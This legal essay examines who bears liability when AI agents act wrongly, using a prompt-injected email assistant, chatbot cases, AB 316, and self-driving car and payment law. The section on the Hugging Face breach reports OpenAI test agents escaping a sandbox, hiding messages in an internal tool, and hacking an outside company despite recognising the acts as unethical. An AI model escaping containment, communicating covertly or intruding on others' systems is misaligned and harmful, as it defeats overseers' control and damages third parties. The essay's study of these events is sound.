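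Section 10, on errors, gives the owner less help than it gives a customer who enters the wrong order herself. It lets an individual undo a mistake, such as ordering 100 laptops instead of 10, if the seller's system gave her no chance to correct it. She must tell the seller promptly, take reasonable steps to return the goods and not have benefited from them. But the section covers errors an individual makes while dealing with someone else's electronic agent. The owner made no error and dealt with nobody, and the agent that went wrong was her own.

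Section 10 also covers agreed security procedures. If the firm and the shop had agreed to confirm every order above $1,000 by telephone, and only the shop skipped the call, the firm could avoid a mistaken order that the call would have caught. Few small customers have such an agreement. Without one, the owner has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake. When only one party was mistaken, the law generally releases that party only if the other side caused the mistake, knew of it or should have known of it, or if enforcing the bargain would be unconscionable.

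In July 2024 the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries may enact. The parties can agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they don't, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. Unlike UETA, the model law bars the other party from relying on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that. The owner would be protected only if both conditions were met. The shop might answer that she could have expected a hijacking because vendors publish warnings about hijacked agents, and that in any case nothing in the order revealed the problem.

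### The limits of an agent's authority

The owner's lawyer would do better to compare the assistant with a human employee. If an office manager bought laptops because a stranger had emailed her to, the firm would have to pay only if she had authority to buy them or if the firm had led the shop to believe she did. American lawyers call the second case apparent authority. It depends on the firm's conduct, such as giving the manager an account with the shop, not on what the manager claimed. The owner told her assistant to answer routine messages and pay bills, but she never told it to take orders from strangers.

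This argument has two problems. The American Law Institute's Restatement of agency law, which courts often follow, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, and an instrument has no authority to exceed. Even if a court applied agency law, apparent authority might still bind the owner, because she had connected the assistant to an account with the shop.

A stolen password may be a closer comparison. If a criminal had logged in as the owner and ordered the laptops, the order would not have been her act, although carelessness with the password might have made her liable on other grounds. The shop would answer that nobody logged in as her, and that her own assistant placed the order under settings she had chosen. Both accounts are accurate, because the attacker made the decision and the owner's machine carried it out, and neither UETA nor the model law determines which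 matters more. For an ordinary-looking order, the shop seems to have the better case, since she could limit what the assistant bought and the shop could see only a valid account. The shop's case would be weaker if the order were for six laptops bound for a new address in another country.

In December 2023 a man talked the chatbot of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, into agreeing to sell him a new car for $1 and describing the offer as legally binding. The dealer did not honour it, and a court would very probably not have forced it to, because the man knew that the dealer had not agreed to the price. Attributing a machine's act to someone matters mostly when neither party has deceived the other.

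### The programmer's state of mind

In *Quoine v B2C2*, the Singapore Court of Appeal had to apply the law of mistake to trades that no human had watched. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. On 19 April 2017, after an oversight by its staff, the exchange's own trading program stopped posting orders and the market emptied. The platform then automatically closed the positions of two customers who had traded with borrowed money, buying ether for them at whatever price was available. It bought from B2C2, a trading firm whose software was offering ether at a preset price of about 10 bitcoin each, some 250 times the market rate. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades, although its terms made completed trades irreversible, and B2C2 sued.

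Quoine argued that the customers had bought by mistake and that B2C2 must have known it. Since software knows nothing, the judges had to examine what a person knew. In February 2020 a majority of four to one considered what Maxime Boonen, the B2C2 director who had written the program, knew from the time he wrote it until the trades took place. They would have set the trades aside if he had realised that only someone making a mistake would accept such a price, and had meant to take advantage of it. But he had chosen the price as a precaution for times when market data ran short, so the contracts stood and Quoine was liable for breaking its agreement. Lord Mance, dissenting, would have considered whether a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

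Under the majority's approach, the owner is unlikely to succeed against the laptop shop, because whoever programmed its checkout expected ordinary orders and had no plan to profit from hijacked assistants. Lord Mance's approach would help her if the order was so unusual that a person at the shop would have stopped it.

The majority stressed that the programs in the case were deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. A programmer's thoughts are a fair guide to what such a program will do, but not to what an agent built on a language model will do. Nobody at the developer or the vendor was thinking about laptops, and the owner, who gave the assistant its instructions, wrote none of its code. A court that looked for the programmer's knowledge might therefore find nothing relevant.

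### What a chatbot tells a customer

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body, decided *Moffatt v Air Canada*, the best-known case on a company's responsibility for its chatbot. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt looked at flights on the airline's website. According to its chatbot, a passenger could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. But the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the airline's rule against such refunds after travel. Moffatt flew and applied for the reduced fare, and Air Canada refused.

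Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for the whole site. He also saw no reason a customer should have to check one part of the website against another. In February 2024 he awarded the customer C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

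Rivers decided the case as negligent misrepresentation, although people often cite it as holding that a chatbot's promise binds its owner. He attributed the chatbot's words to Air Canada, then found the airline liable because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. If a criminal had planted the false rule in the chatbot's source material, Air Canada could at least have tried to show that it had guarded against that. The decision does not bind other courts.

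A German court went further in June 2026 when it held Google liable for the AI summaries that appear above its search results. Schneier (2026) reports in *AI and Liability* that the court called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". It rejected Google's arguments that users can check the answers and generally know not to trust AI blindly. Schneier, a security specialist, cautions that the ruling may not survive, but its reasoning bears directly on hijacked agents. Someone who reads a search summary still has a decision point because she can follow the links before relying on it. If that does not excuse Google, a vendor can hardly use the same defence when its customer had no chance to check.

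The defence is weaker still against a person who is not a user. Schneier also describes the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac, who is suing in Ontario because a Google summary falsely identified him as a sex offender. A careful reader could have looked further, but that does not help MacIsaac. The accounting firm's clients are in much the same position, because someone else chose the software and they suffer from its mistakes.

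Schneier would treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, just as a company is bound when its human agent signs a contract. Otherwise, he argues, companies would replace employees with software partly to escape liability for mistakes. This is a strong reason not to let a deployer deny responsibility for its chatbot. The comparison with human agents is less helpful for injected instructions, because the law limits a human agent's authority, and an employee who takes orders from a stranger has usually exceeded it.

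### The excuse that California has abolished

California's AB 316 addresses the argument about separate entities. Since 1 January 2026, it has barred defendants from arguing that an AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law covers deployers and users as well as AI companies, so in California the owner could not use that defense if the clients sued the accounting firm, and the vendor could not use it if she sued the vendor.

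AB 316 removes one defence but creates no new claim. A plaintiff must still prove duty, breach and every other element of the cause of action. The statute also preserves the other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. The assistant's vendor could therefore still argue that a criminal caused the loss, that the vendor took reasonable care, or that the owner gave the assistant far more access than it needed.

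It may be hard to tell the forbidden defence from the permitted one. A company that may not argue that the AI acted by itself may still argue that it could not have foreseen what the AI would do, and the same expert could testify for both. Courts will have to stop defendants from presenting the first argument as the second. This should be manageable for ordinary prompt injection, since vendors have published so many warnings about it. It is harder when an AI does something that nobody outside a laboratory had seen before.

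### An attack with no user

The OpenAI test agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had no customer, and no outsider had planted instructions for them, so the break-in was OpenAI's act, if it was anyone's.

The most detailed account comes from a complaint by the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), which draws heavily on OpenAI's own technical report and one by METR, a research nonprofit. According to the complaint, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of an unreleased model without the filters that restrain such activity in its products. It had sealed the agents off from the internet except for an internal copy of Artifactory, a software tool. The agents turned Artifactory into a hidden message board, used a flaw in it to reach the internet by 26 May, and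 took administrator control of Artifactory on 26 June. OpenAI took the compromised copy offline on 5 July and resumed testing on 7 July.

According to the complaint, agents used leaked login details on 10 and 11 July to request access to private datasets at Hugging Face. They also uploaded a malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's servers disclose more credentials. Within 13 hours of first running code in one part of the system, they had administrative control of several server clusters. About 700 agents took part, and some recognised in their reasoning that the conduct was "out of scope and unethical". Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose model was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI identified the model as its own, as Axios reported in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

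The dates could matter a great deal in court. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) relied on OpenAI's first account, in which the models got out on 9 July, two days before the breach. By the complaint's chronology, the company had more than six weeks to notice.

Hugging Face has the most obvious claim but did not sue. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for a full record of what the agents had done and for $100 million of computing power, and OpenAI had agreed to neither by the end of July, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said his group sued because Hugging Face had not.

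### The nonprofit's suit and the state's

LASST filed its case in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September. It alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law, which applies to anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone else to access it. It cites AB 316 to counter the defense that the agents did the hacking. LASST sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which doesn't allow private plaintiffs to recover damages. It seeks an injunction that would forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers, directly or through AI agents. Whitmer told Lotz that he hoped an order would push the whole industry to change how it develops models (*OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

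OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Its most obvious argument is that the agents did nothing to LASST. The nonprofit says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public on the incident. That claim has some legal support, because in 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted that an organisation can suffer the injury needed to sue by spending staff time to counter a practice that threatens its mission. But the work must have had a purpose apart from the litigation, and OpenAI could dispute that it did, because LASST is a group of lawyers whose mission includes suing AI companies.

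California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, does not have this problem when he sues on behalf of the state. His complaint of 16 November, in the same court, alleges a public nuisance and unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) counts the Hugging Face hack among at least 80 incidents in which OpenAI lost control of its agents during testing. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that the state wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and surrender the profits from them. The state also seeks civil penalties, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026). The Unfair Competition Law caps those at $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents once, the total would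 be $200,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. The total could be far higher if the court counted each misleading statement to each customer as a violation.

By suing OpenAI for public nuisance, Bonta has largely avoided the problem of attributing the agents' acts to the company. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with the rights of the public at large, and California courts have applied the idea to companies that promoted lead paint while knowing its dangers. On this theory, the wrongful act is the decision by people at OpenAI to test dangerous models in a leaky environment. The state therefore has less need to show that the agents' acts or purposes were the company's. The complaint dismisses "science fiction fantasies" about rogue AI and claims that the attack was entirely foreseeable (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

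OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out the company for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the company's published reports and stronger safeguards, and promised to keep working with the attorney general's office. It is relevant that other laboratories have the same problem, but this does not fully answer the suit. Learned Hand, the judge in the barge case, held in 1932 that a tug owner could be at fault for going to sea without a working radio even though most of the industry did the same. Both California suits are at an early stage, and neither would compensate Hugging Face for its losses.

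### Intent in the hacking statutes

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), seems to cover a break-in with stolen credentials. It applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information from it. The legal news site Above the Law argues that OpenAI's models met even the intent requirement, because they were trying to get into Hugging Face's systems and the statute requires purpose but not malice.

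But a court would need a person who had that purpose. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit first considered an AI agent under the CFAA in August 2026, in *Amazon v Perplexity*. Perplexity sells a browser with an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. The assistant sends pictures of the user's screen to Perplexity's servers, which send back directions for navigating the site. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep out and won a preliminary injunction in March. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the appeal judges set the injunction aside because they thought the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. The law firm ZwillGen reports that the court also held that an AI agent is not a person under the statute and so cannot be the one who intends the access.

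The Amazon v. Perplexity ruling weakens the argument in Above the Law if it means that a model's purpose counts only when it is also some person's purpose. Prosecutors would then have to find somebody at OpenAI who meant to enter Hugging Face's systems, and nothing published so far suggests that anybody did. But the ruling doesn't clear OpenAI, because OpenAI had no user to whom a court could attribute the access, and the judges were deciding only whether Amazon was likely to win on the facts before them. OpenAI's agents also contacted the outside servers themselves, and Ropes & Gray's *In Law360, Attorneys Examine What Amazon v. Perplexity Decision Means* (2026) suggests that the result may depend on whether the user's device or the AI itself makes that contact.

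Cohen and colleagues, who advise companies on such charges, see a way round the problem in one clause of the CFAA. It covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and as a result "recklessly causes damage". Switching off the safeguards on a model that is skilled at hacking and still connected to the outside world could well be reckless. They cite the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program spread through university, government and military computers and did damage without further direction from him. They also cite a claim against Porsche over a remote software update that harmed customers' cars.

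Those precedents do not cover unintended access. Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers, and Porsche meant to update the cars, but each misjudged the damage. OpenAI says it meant to keep its agents inside a test environment. On that account, the access was not intentional, and the clause on recklessness does not make up for that.

Wilful blindness might be enough to establish knowledge. American courts treat a person as knowing a fact if she believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. LASST alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access either knowingly or in wilful blindness. Its best evidence is that, in the week before the breach, the company shut down a tool that the agents had taken over, then restarted the tests after two days. But knowing that agents have taken over an internal tool is not the same as knowing that they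 will attack an outsider. AB 316 bars a company from pleading that its AI acted autonomously, but the company can still deny knowledge, which the plaintiff has to prove. The Ninth Circuit also rejected Amazon's claim under the California computer crime law on which LASST relies, though state courts need not follow a federal court's reading of state law, and that law's words about causing access may reach further.

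In June 2026 President Trump ordered prosecutors to give priority to cases against people who use AI to access computers illegally, but an executive order cannot change what a jury must find. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record the reasons for every decision to reduce safeguards, since a documented risk assessment can rebut a charge of recklessness. The same record would also show which risks the company knew about. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has a similar gap, because its basic offence requires a person to intend to gain access and to know that the access is unauthorised. Legislators could extend either statute to people who are reckless about the access itself.

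Hacking law fits the criminal in the invented case much better. He knew he had no permission to obtain the tax records and used the assistant to get them. It fits the vendor badly, because failing to stop a hack is different from intending one.

### The shop, the clients and the vendor

The owner will probably have to pay for the laptops. Her assistant placed an ordinary-looking order through her account, and the shop had no reason to doubt it. To avoid paying, she would have to show that the shop knew or should have known that something was wrong, or persuade a court to treat a hijacked agent like a stolen password. The $18,000 transfer is different because UETA leaves most bank payments to other law, which may protect a customer from having to cover a payment she did not authorise.

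She can't answer the clients by arguing that the assistant, rather than the firm, sent their records. That argument failed for Air Canada, and AB 316 bars it in California. The clients still need a legal ground for making the firm pay, such as negligence or a breach of data protection law.

None of this helps the firm recover its money from the vendor. UETA and the UNCITRAL model law deal with the two sides of a transaction, not with a user and the company that made her software. The cases seldom separate user from vendor either. B2C2's own director wrote its trading program, Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked, and LASST describes OpenAI as both developer and deployer. *Amazon v Perplexity* does separate them, and there the court attributed the access to the user and did not hold the vendor responsible. If a hijacked shopping assistant entered part of a website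 without authorization, the same reasoning would attribute the intrusion to a user who did not intend it, and perhaps only the attacker would have broken the hacking law.

The data-protection lawyer Ilia Kolochenko expects operators to bear the loss in practice. In The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*, he warns that a company is fully liable for its security testing tool even if the tool runs on another company's model, and that suing the vendor rarely works because the contract's disclaimers are usually enforceable. The accounting firm accepted such a contract when it subscribed. Unless some other rule overrides those terms, the firm could owe $6,000 to the shop and compensation to its own clients, and recover at most what the vendor agreed to pay.

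## What courts and legislatures did when cars began to drive themselves

Cars are the best-documented example of people handing control to a machine, because they record their own movements and public investigators publish reports on serious crashes. Cruise control held the speed, later systems steered and braked while the driver watched the road, and some taxis now carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. People died in crashes as cars took over more of the driving, and courts, prosecutors and legislatures had to decide how much responsibility had passed from the driver to the company that made the software.

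Engineers grade these systems by level. At level 2 the car steers and brakes, but the driver must keep watching. At level 3 the driver may look away until the car asks them to take over. At level 4 the car needs no human driver within the area it was designed for. The hardest cases so far have involved people who were supposed to be watching but weren't.

### The safety driver in Arizona

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, sat behind the wheel and was supposed to take over if the system failed.

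The car's sensors detected Herzberg about six seconds before the impact, probably early enough to brake, according to KQED. But the software classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle, and kept changing its prediction of where she was going. The software's designers had made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk, as WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* reports. The software identified a bicycle moving into the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to stop. Uber had switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving and relied on Vasquez to brake in an emergency. The system was not designed to alert her, according to investigators quoted by Connecticut Public (2018).

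Vasquez looked down for several seconds and looked up just before the impact. She told investigators that she had been monitoring the system's display and had not used either of her phones. The Tempe police concluded that she had been watching a television show.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates major transport accidents, reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone. It thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least slow down. The NTSB also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly and doing too little to keep its safety drivers alert. A few months before the crash, the company had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one.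 It filmed the drivers but rarely reviewed the recordings.

Uber settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, on undisclosed terms. Prosecutors decided in March 2019 that they had no basis for charging the company. In 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to a lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation.

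### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names what may have happened to Vasquez. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in an automated system, a human with little control may absorb the blame when the system fails. According to a summary by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers who work in industry, this protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator", whether or not anyone intends it to.

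The prosecution fits this description. Many people contributed to Herzberg's death through their decisions, including the engineers who left jaywalkers out of the design and the managers who removed the second crew member, but only Vasquez faced a criminal charge. Her carelessness was also much easier to prosecute because it happened on camera in the minutes before the crash, while Uber's was spread over many people and months.

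Vasquez could still brake, and she had a clear duty to watch the road. She had less control than an ordinary driver, mainly because Uber had asked her to stay alert for hours in case a usually reliable machine failed, which people do badly. This is a reason to blame Uber as well, but it doesn't clear her. The settlement also complicates the question of blame, because Uber, which escaped prosecution, was the one that paid the family.

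### Benavides v. Tesla

A Florida jury had to divide responsibility for a fatal crash between a careless driver and Tesla. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a level 2 system, so he should have been watching the road. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo (Insurance Journal, 2026).

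McGee admitted fault, and he settled with the victims before the trial. Tesla argued that he alone was to blame. He had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control, and Tesla's instructions told drivers to stay attentive.

The plaintiffs replied that Tesla had made this kind of inattention likely. Their lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, argued that the name "Autopilot" itself showed a willingness to mislead people, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash*. McGee testified that he had trusted the technology too much and had expected the car to brake for an obstacle. The plaintiffs also attacked Tesla's driver monitoring, which detected pressure on the steering wheel but could not detect where a driver was looking. Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it had not designed the system for. In 2017, after an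 earlier fatal crash, the NTSB had recommended that carmakers restrict such use and monitor drivers better.

In August 2025 the jury assigned 33% of the responsibility to Tesla and 67% to the driver, McGee. Total compensation came to about $129 million. Tesla's share was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Because of the punitive damages, Tesla owed far more than McGee, although the jury found him twice as responsible for the crash.

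Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to throw out the verdict, arguing, among other things, that jurors should not have heard Elon Musk's public claims about Autopilot. Electrek (2026) considered this argument weak because Tesla had used those claims to sell the feature. Bloom refused the request in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict. Electrek also reports that Tesla had earlier rejected a $60 million settlement.

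Tesla has appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending in the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. In July 2026 the Chamber, a business lobby, urged the court to overturn the verdict, arguing that it would require carmakers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the verdict reversed, or the punitive award cut to three times the compensatory damages (Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). If that limit were based on Tesla's own share of the compensatory damages, the punitive award would fall from $200 million to about $128 million.

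Even if the appeal succeeds, the trial shows how a jury may treat a warning to supervise a machine. The jurors accepted that McGee should have been watching and still held Tesla partly responsible because it had made it easy for him not to. But bystanders brought that claim, whereas the owner of the accounting firm would be suing over her own loss, and a court could reduce her damages for her own carelessness.

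A closer comparison is a Californian case in which the driver himself was killed. In February 2023 a Tesla Model S on Autopilot hit a fire engine blocking a motorway lane, killing Genesis Mendoza Martinez and seriously injuring his brother. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reports that the judge allowed a claim that Tesla had misrepresented what Autopilot could do. Tesla settled on secret terms in September 2026, before a jury heard the case. Such settlements may compensate families, but they give other courts little guidance.

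### Britain makes the insurer pay first

In all three American cases the victims' families had to sue or negotiate with a large company. The British Parliament gave victims a quicker way to get compensation when the car is one that can drive itself without supervision. Under the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, if such a car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate anyone injured, including the person in the driver's seat. The victim has to prove that the car caused the accident, but not that anybody was careless or that the software was defective.

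The insurer can then recover the money from anyone else who would have been liable to the victim, such as the manufacturer or another driver. Companies that can afford experts still argue about the software, but the victim doesn't have to wait for the result.

Parliament left the user with some responsibility. Contributory negligence can still reduce a victim's compensation, and for this purpose the Act treats the car's behaviour as the insurer's fault, because the insurer did nothing wrong. The person in charge of the car gets nothing from the insurer if the accident was wholly due to her negligence in letting it drive itself when that was not appropriate. A policy can also exclude cover for an insured person's own injuries if they result directly from her failure to install an update that she knew, or should have known, was critical for safety.

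These rules resemble the vendor's argument that a user should be held responsible for deciding to switch an agent on. But under the British version, a bad decision to engage the system defeats the claim only if it was the whole cause of the accident. Otherwise, it only reduces the award.

### When the driver stops being the driver

Legislators had to settle criminal liability as well as compensation. Someone in the driver's seat of a speeding car would ordinarily be committing an offence, even if software had chosen the speed. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* deals with this by creating a legal role, the "user-in-charge", for a person who is in the car and in a position to take control while an authorised self-driving feature drives.

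While the self-driving feature is on, the user is not criminally liable for how the car drives. For example, if she switches it on when she joins a motorway and starts watching a film on the car's built-in screen, she commits no offence if the car then breaks the speed limit.

Her position changes if the car issues a "transition demand", a warning that she must take over within a set time. The 2024 Act doesn't specify how long she gets. *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, a government call for evidence from December 2025, describes ten seconds as the usual international minimum. The car must drive safely until the time runs out and deal safely with the situation if she doesn't respond. Once the time has run out, she loses her immunity unless the offence results from the car's failure to deal safely with her lack of response.

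If she does take over, she is the driver again. But she is not guilty of an offence that the car made unavoidable, such as hitting another vehicle a second after she takes the wheel, provided she drove as well as a careful and competent driver would.

The immunity also doesn't cover a car that the user-in-charge leaves parked illegally, an unpaid toll, or a feature that she has tampered with so that it works where it isn't authorised. She must stay awake, sober and in the driving seat, hold a licence and keep off her mobile phone. She commits a separate offence if she switches the feature on when it would be obvious to a careful user that the car is in a dangerous state. If prosecutors charge her over the car's driving, she has to prove that she was the user-in-charge at the time and that the period for taking over had not ended.

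Every authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company with general responsibility for keeping the car safe and legal. The government can fine this company, order it to change the car's behaviour or require it to compensate other road users. These powers apply whenever the car does something that would be an offence if a person were driving. Under the Act, officials must assume that nothing can be proved about that hypothetical driver's state of mind, which avoids the problem American courts face when they look for intent in a hacking case.

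Criminal law still applies to people at the company. If the company withholds or falsifies safety information that would have revealed a heightened risk, and that kind of danger then kills someone, those responsible could face up to 14 years in prison. If a car has no user-in-charge, a licensed operator must watch for problems during the journey, and the people inside are passengers.

Most of this is not yet in force.

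| Provision | Status |
|---|---|
| Insurer pays first (2018 Act) | In force since April 2021, but only for cars the government has listed as self-driving |
| Offence of tampering with self-driving software | In force since January 2026 |
| Permits for automated passenger services | In force since May 2026 |
| Limits on marketing cars as self-driving | From 7 January 2027 |
| Authorisation of cars and user-in-charge immunity | Not in force; expected in the second half of 2027 |

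The UK government cannot authorise any car until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles, and consultation on a draft closed only in September 2026. The 2027 estimate comes from CMS, a law firm. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* describes the limits on marketing. These limits address the complaint about Tesla's use of "Autopilot" before anyone crashes, instead of leaving it to a jury afterwards.

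Companies have been cautious even where the law has changed. Popa (2026) reports in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that the city's first robotaxi service, which runs Wayve's cars through Uber, uses ordinary private-hire licences, which require a human driver. The permit that would allow the cars to run without one remains unused. Britain therefore has no experience yet to show whether immunity makes users careless or whether insurers can recover their money from manufacturers.

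### How far the comparison goes

Like the user of a self-driving car, the user of an email assistant hands over a task and may remain its supervisor in name. If the vendor tells the owner of the accounting firm to check what her assistant does, that is much the same instruction Tesla gave McGee. But McGee could have looked up and seen the intersection, and Vasquez could have seen Herzberg. The owner had no comparable way to see the hidden instructions, so blaming her would be a clearer example of a moral crumple zone than the Uber prosecution was.

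The assistant's user is more like a user-in-charge, who is allowed to look away. An approval prompt could then serve as a transition demand. Vendors could also borrow the British requirement that a car deal safely with a user who fails to respond, so an assistant that gets no answer to a payment request should not make the payment. This approach is weaker for assistants because a car can issue a demand when it detects that it can't cope, whereas a hijacked assistant may process a fraudulent bill as routine without asking for approval.

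The biggest difference between self-driving cars and assistants is the role of attackers. Most car crashes result from mistakes, and a repair that prevents a mistake keeps working, but a criminal who fails to hijack an assistant can rewrite the email and try again. The British Acts were not written mainly with attackers in mind, though the 2024 Act makes it an offence for outsiders to cause a self-driving car to kill someone, for example by interfering with road signs. The insurer's duty under the 2018 Act could also depend on how an attack works, because a car is "driving itself" only if no individual is controlling it. A car fooled by an altered road sign would still be driving itself, but if a hacker steered it remotely, the insurer could argue that it wasn't.

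Indirect prompt injection is closer to the altered road sign, because the attacker supplies false information and the agent acts on it. On that reasoning, a similar law for software would cover the $18,000 payment, but someone would have to pay for the loss first. Parliament could assign that duty to motor insurers because drivers already had to be insured. No comparable rule requires the owner or her vendor to insure an email assistant, and insurers might be wary of offering such cover because one email could cause losses to thousands of customers on the same night.

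Email assistants also reach the market without a equivalent of Britain's authorisation test for self-driving cars, which requires a car to be able to drive itself safely and legally. The safety principles behind that test must aim for a standard at least as high as that of careful and competent human drivers. A vendor can publish its own results against prompt injection, but no public body has to approve them before a customer links a bank account. After a loss, a court would have to work out the standard to decide whether the assistant was safe enough.

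The British government is also considering a rule that would make companies keep crash data for 39 months. This would cover the three years in which an injured person can sue, plus three months to retrieve the data. The data would show whether the car was driving itself. The owner would need similar records from her vendor, which may already have deleted them.

Finally, lawmakers designed the car rules around physical harm. The 2018 Act covers death, injury and damage to property, so even a version extended to software would not obviously cover a bank transfer or a stolen tax record. User-in-charge immunity would help the owner even less, because nobody is threatening to prosecute her and she wants to recover her $18,000.

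## How payment law divides losses the customer did not choose

Payment law already divides losses according to whether the customer made the decision. If a thief uses a stolen card, the bank usually bears the loss. If a fraudster persuades the customer to send the money herself, she has traditionally borne it. Neither rule fits well when an attacker hijacks the customer's software assistant and has it send the money, because her own software made the payment but she didn't decide to make it.

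### The American rule for consumers

Congress passed the Electronic Fund Transfer Act in 1978, and Regulation E contains the rules that implement it. A transfer is unauthorised under Regulation E if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2021) explains. The consumer's share of the loss then depends on how quickly she reports the problem.

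| When she tells the bank | The most she can lose |
|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning that her card or login is lost or stolen | $50 |
| Later than that | $500 |
| More than 60 days after the bank sent a statement showing an unauthorised transfer | No limit for transfers after the 60th day that an earlier report would have prevented |

A customer's carelessness does not raise these limits. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gives the example of a customer who writes her PIN on her debit card. A state court might call that negligent, but the bank can't charge her more for it. The bank also has to prove that she authorised the transfer. Under the U.S. Code, it can apply the $500 limit only to losses that it shows a prompt report would have prevented.

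Regulation E largely excludes wires, so suppose the private user's $18,000 left by ordinary electronic transfer. If the transfer was unauthorised, she loses at most $50, or $500 if she delays reporting the problem after discovering it. Even if she overlooks the payment on her statement for months, her liability is unlimited only for later transfers. If the transfer was authorised, she loses all $18,000.

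### Whether the user gave a hijacked assistant access

The bank would rely on an exception in Regulation E. A transfer is not unauthorised if the consumer gave the person who made it an "access device", meaning a card, code or other means of access to her account. If a woman lends her brother her debit card to withdraw $50 and he withdraws $500, she bears the whole $500. She remains liable for whatever he takes until she tells the bank that he no longer has permission.

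The user gave her assistant access to her account too. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Goodwin, treats the dispute between customer and bank as largely settled. According to the briefing, a customer who has shared her login with a person or an AI bears the consequences unless she had told the bank that she was withdrawing permission or the bank failed to follow its own security procedures.

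The wording helps the bank less than this suggests. The exception applies to a "person", which the CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* limits to human beings and organisations, and an assistant is neither. The bank could answer that the vendor is an organisation and that she gave her login to the vendor. That argument is more convincing if the assistant runs on the vendor's servers than if it runs on her laptop. Or the bank could call the assistant her tool, as the American statute on electronic contracts does, and say that she initiated the transfer herself.

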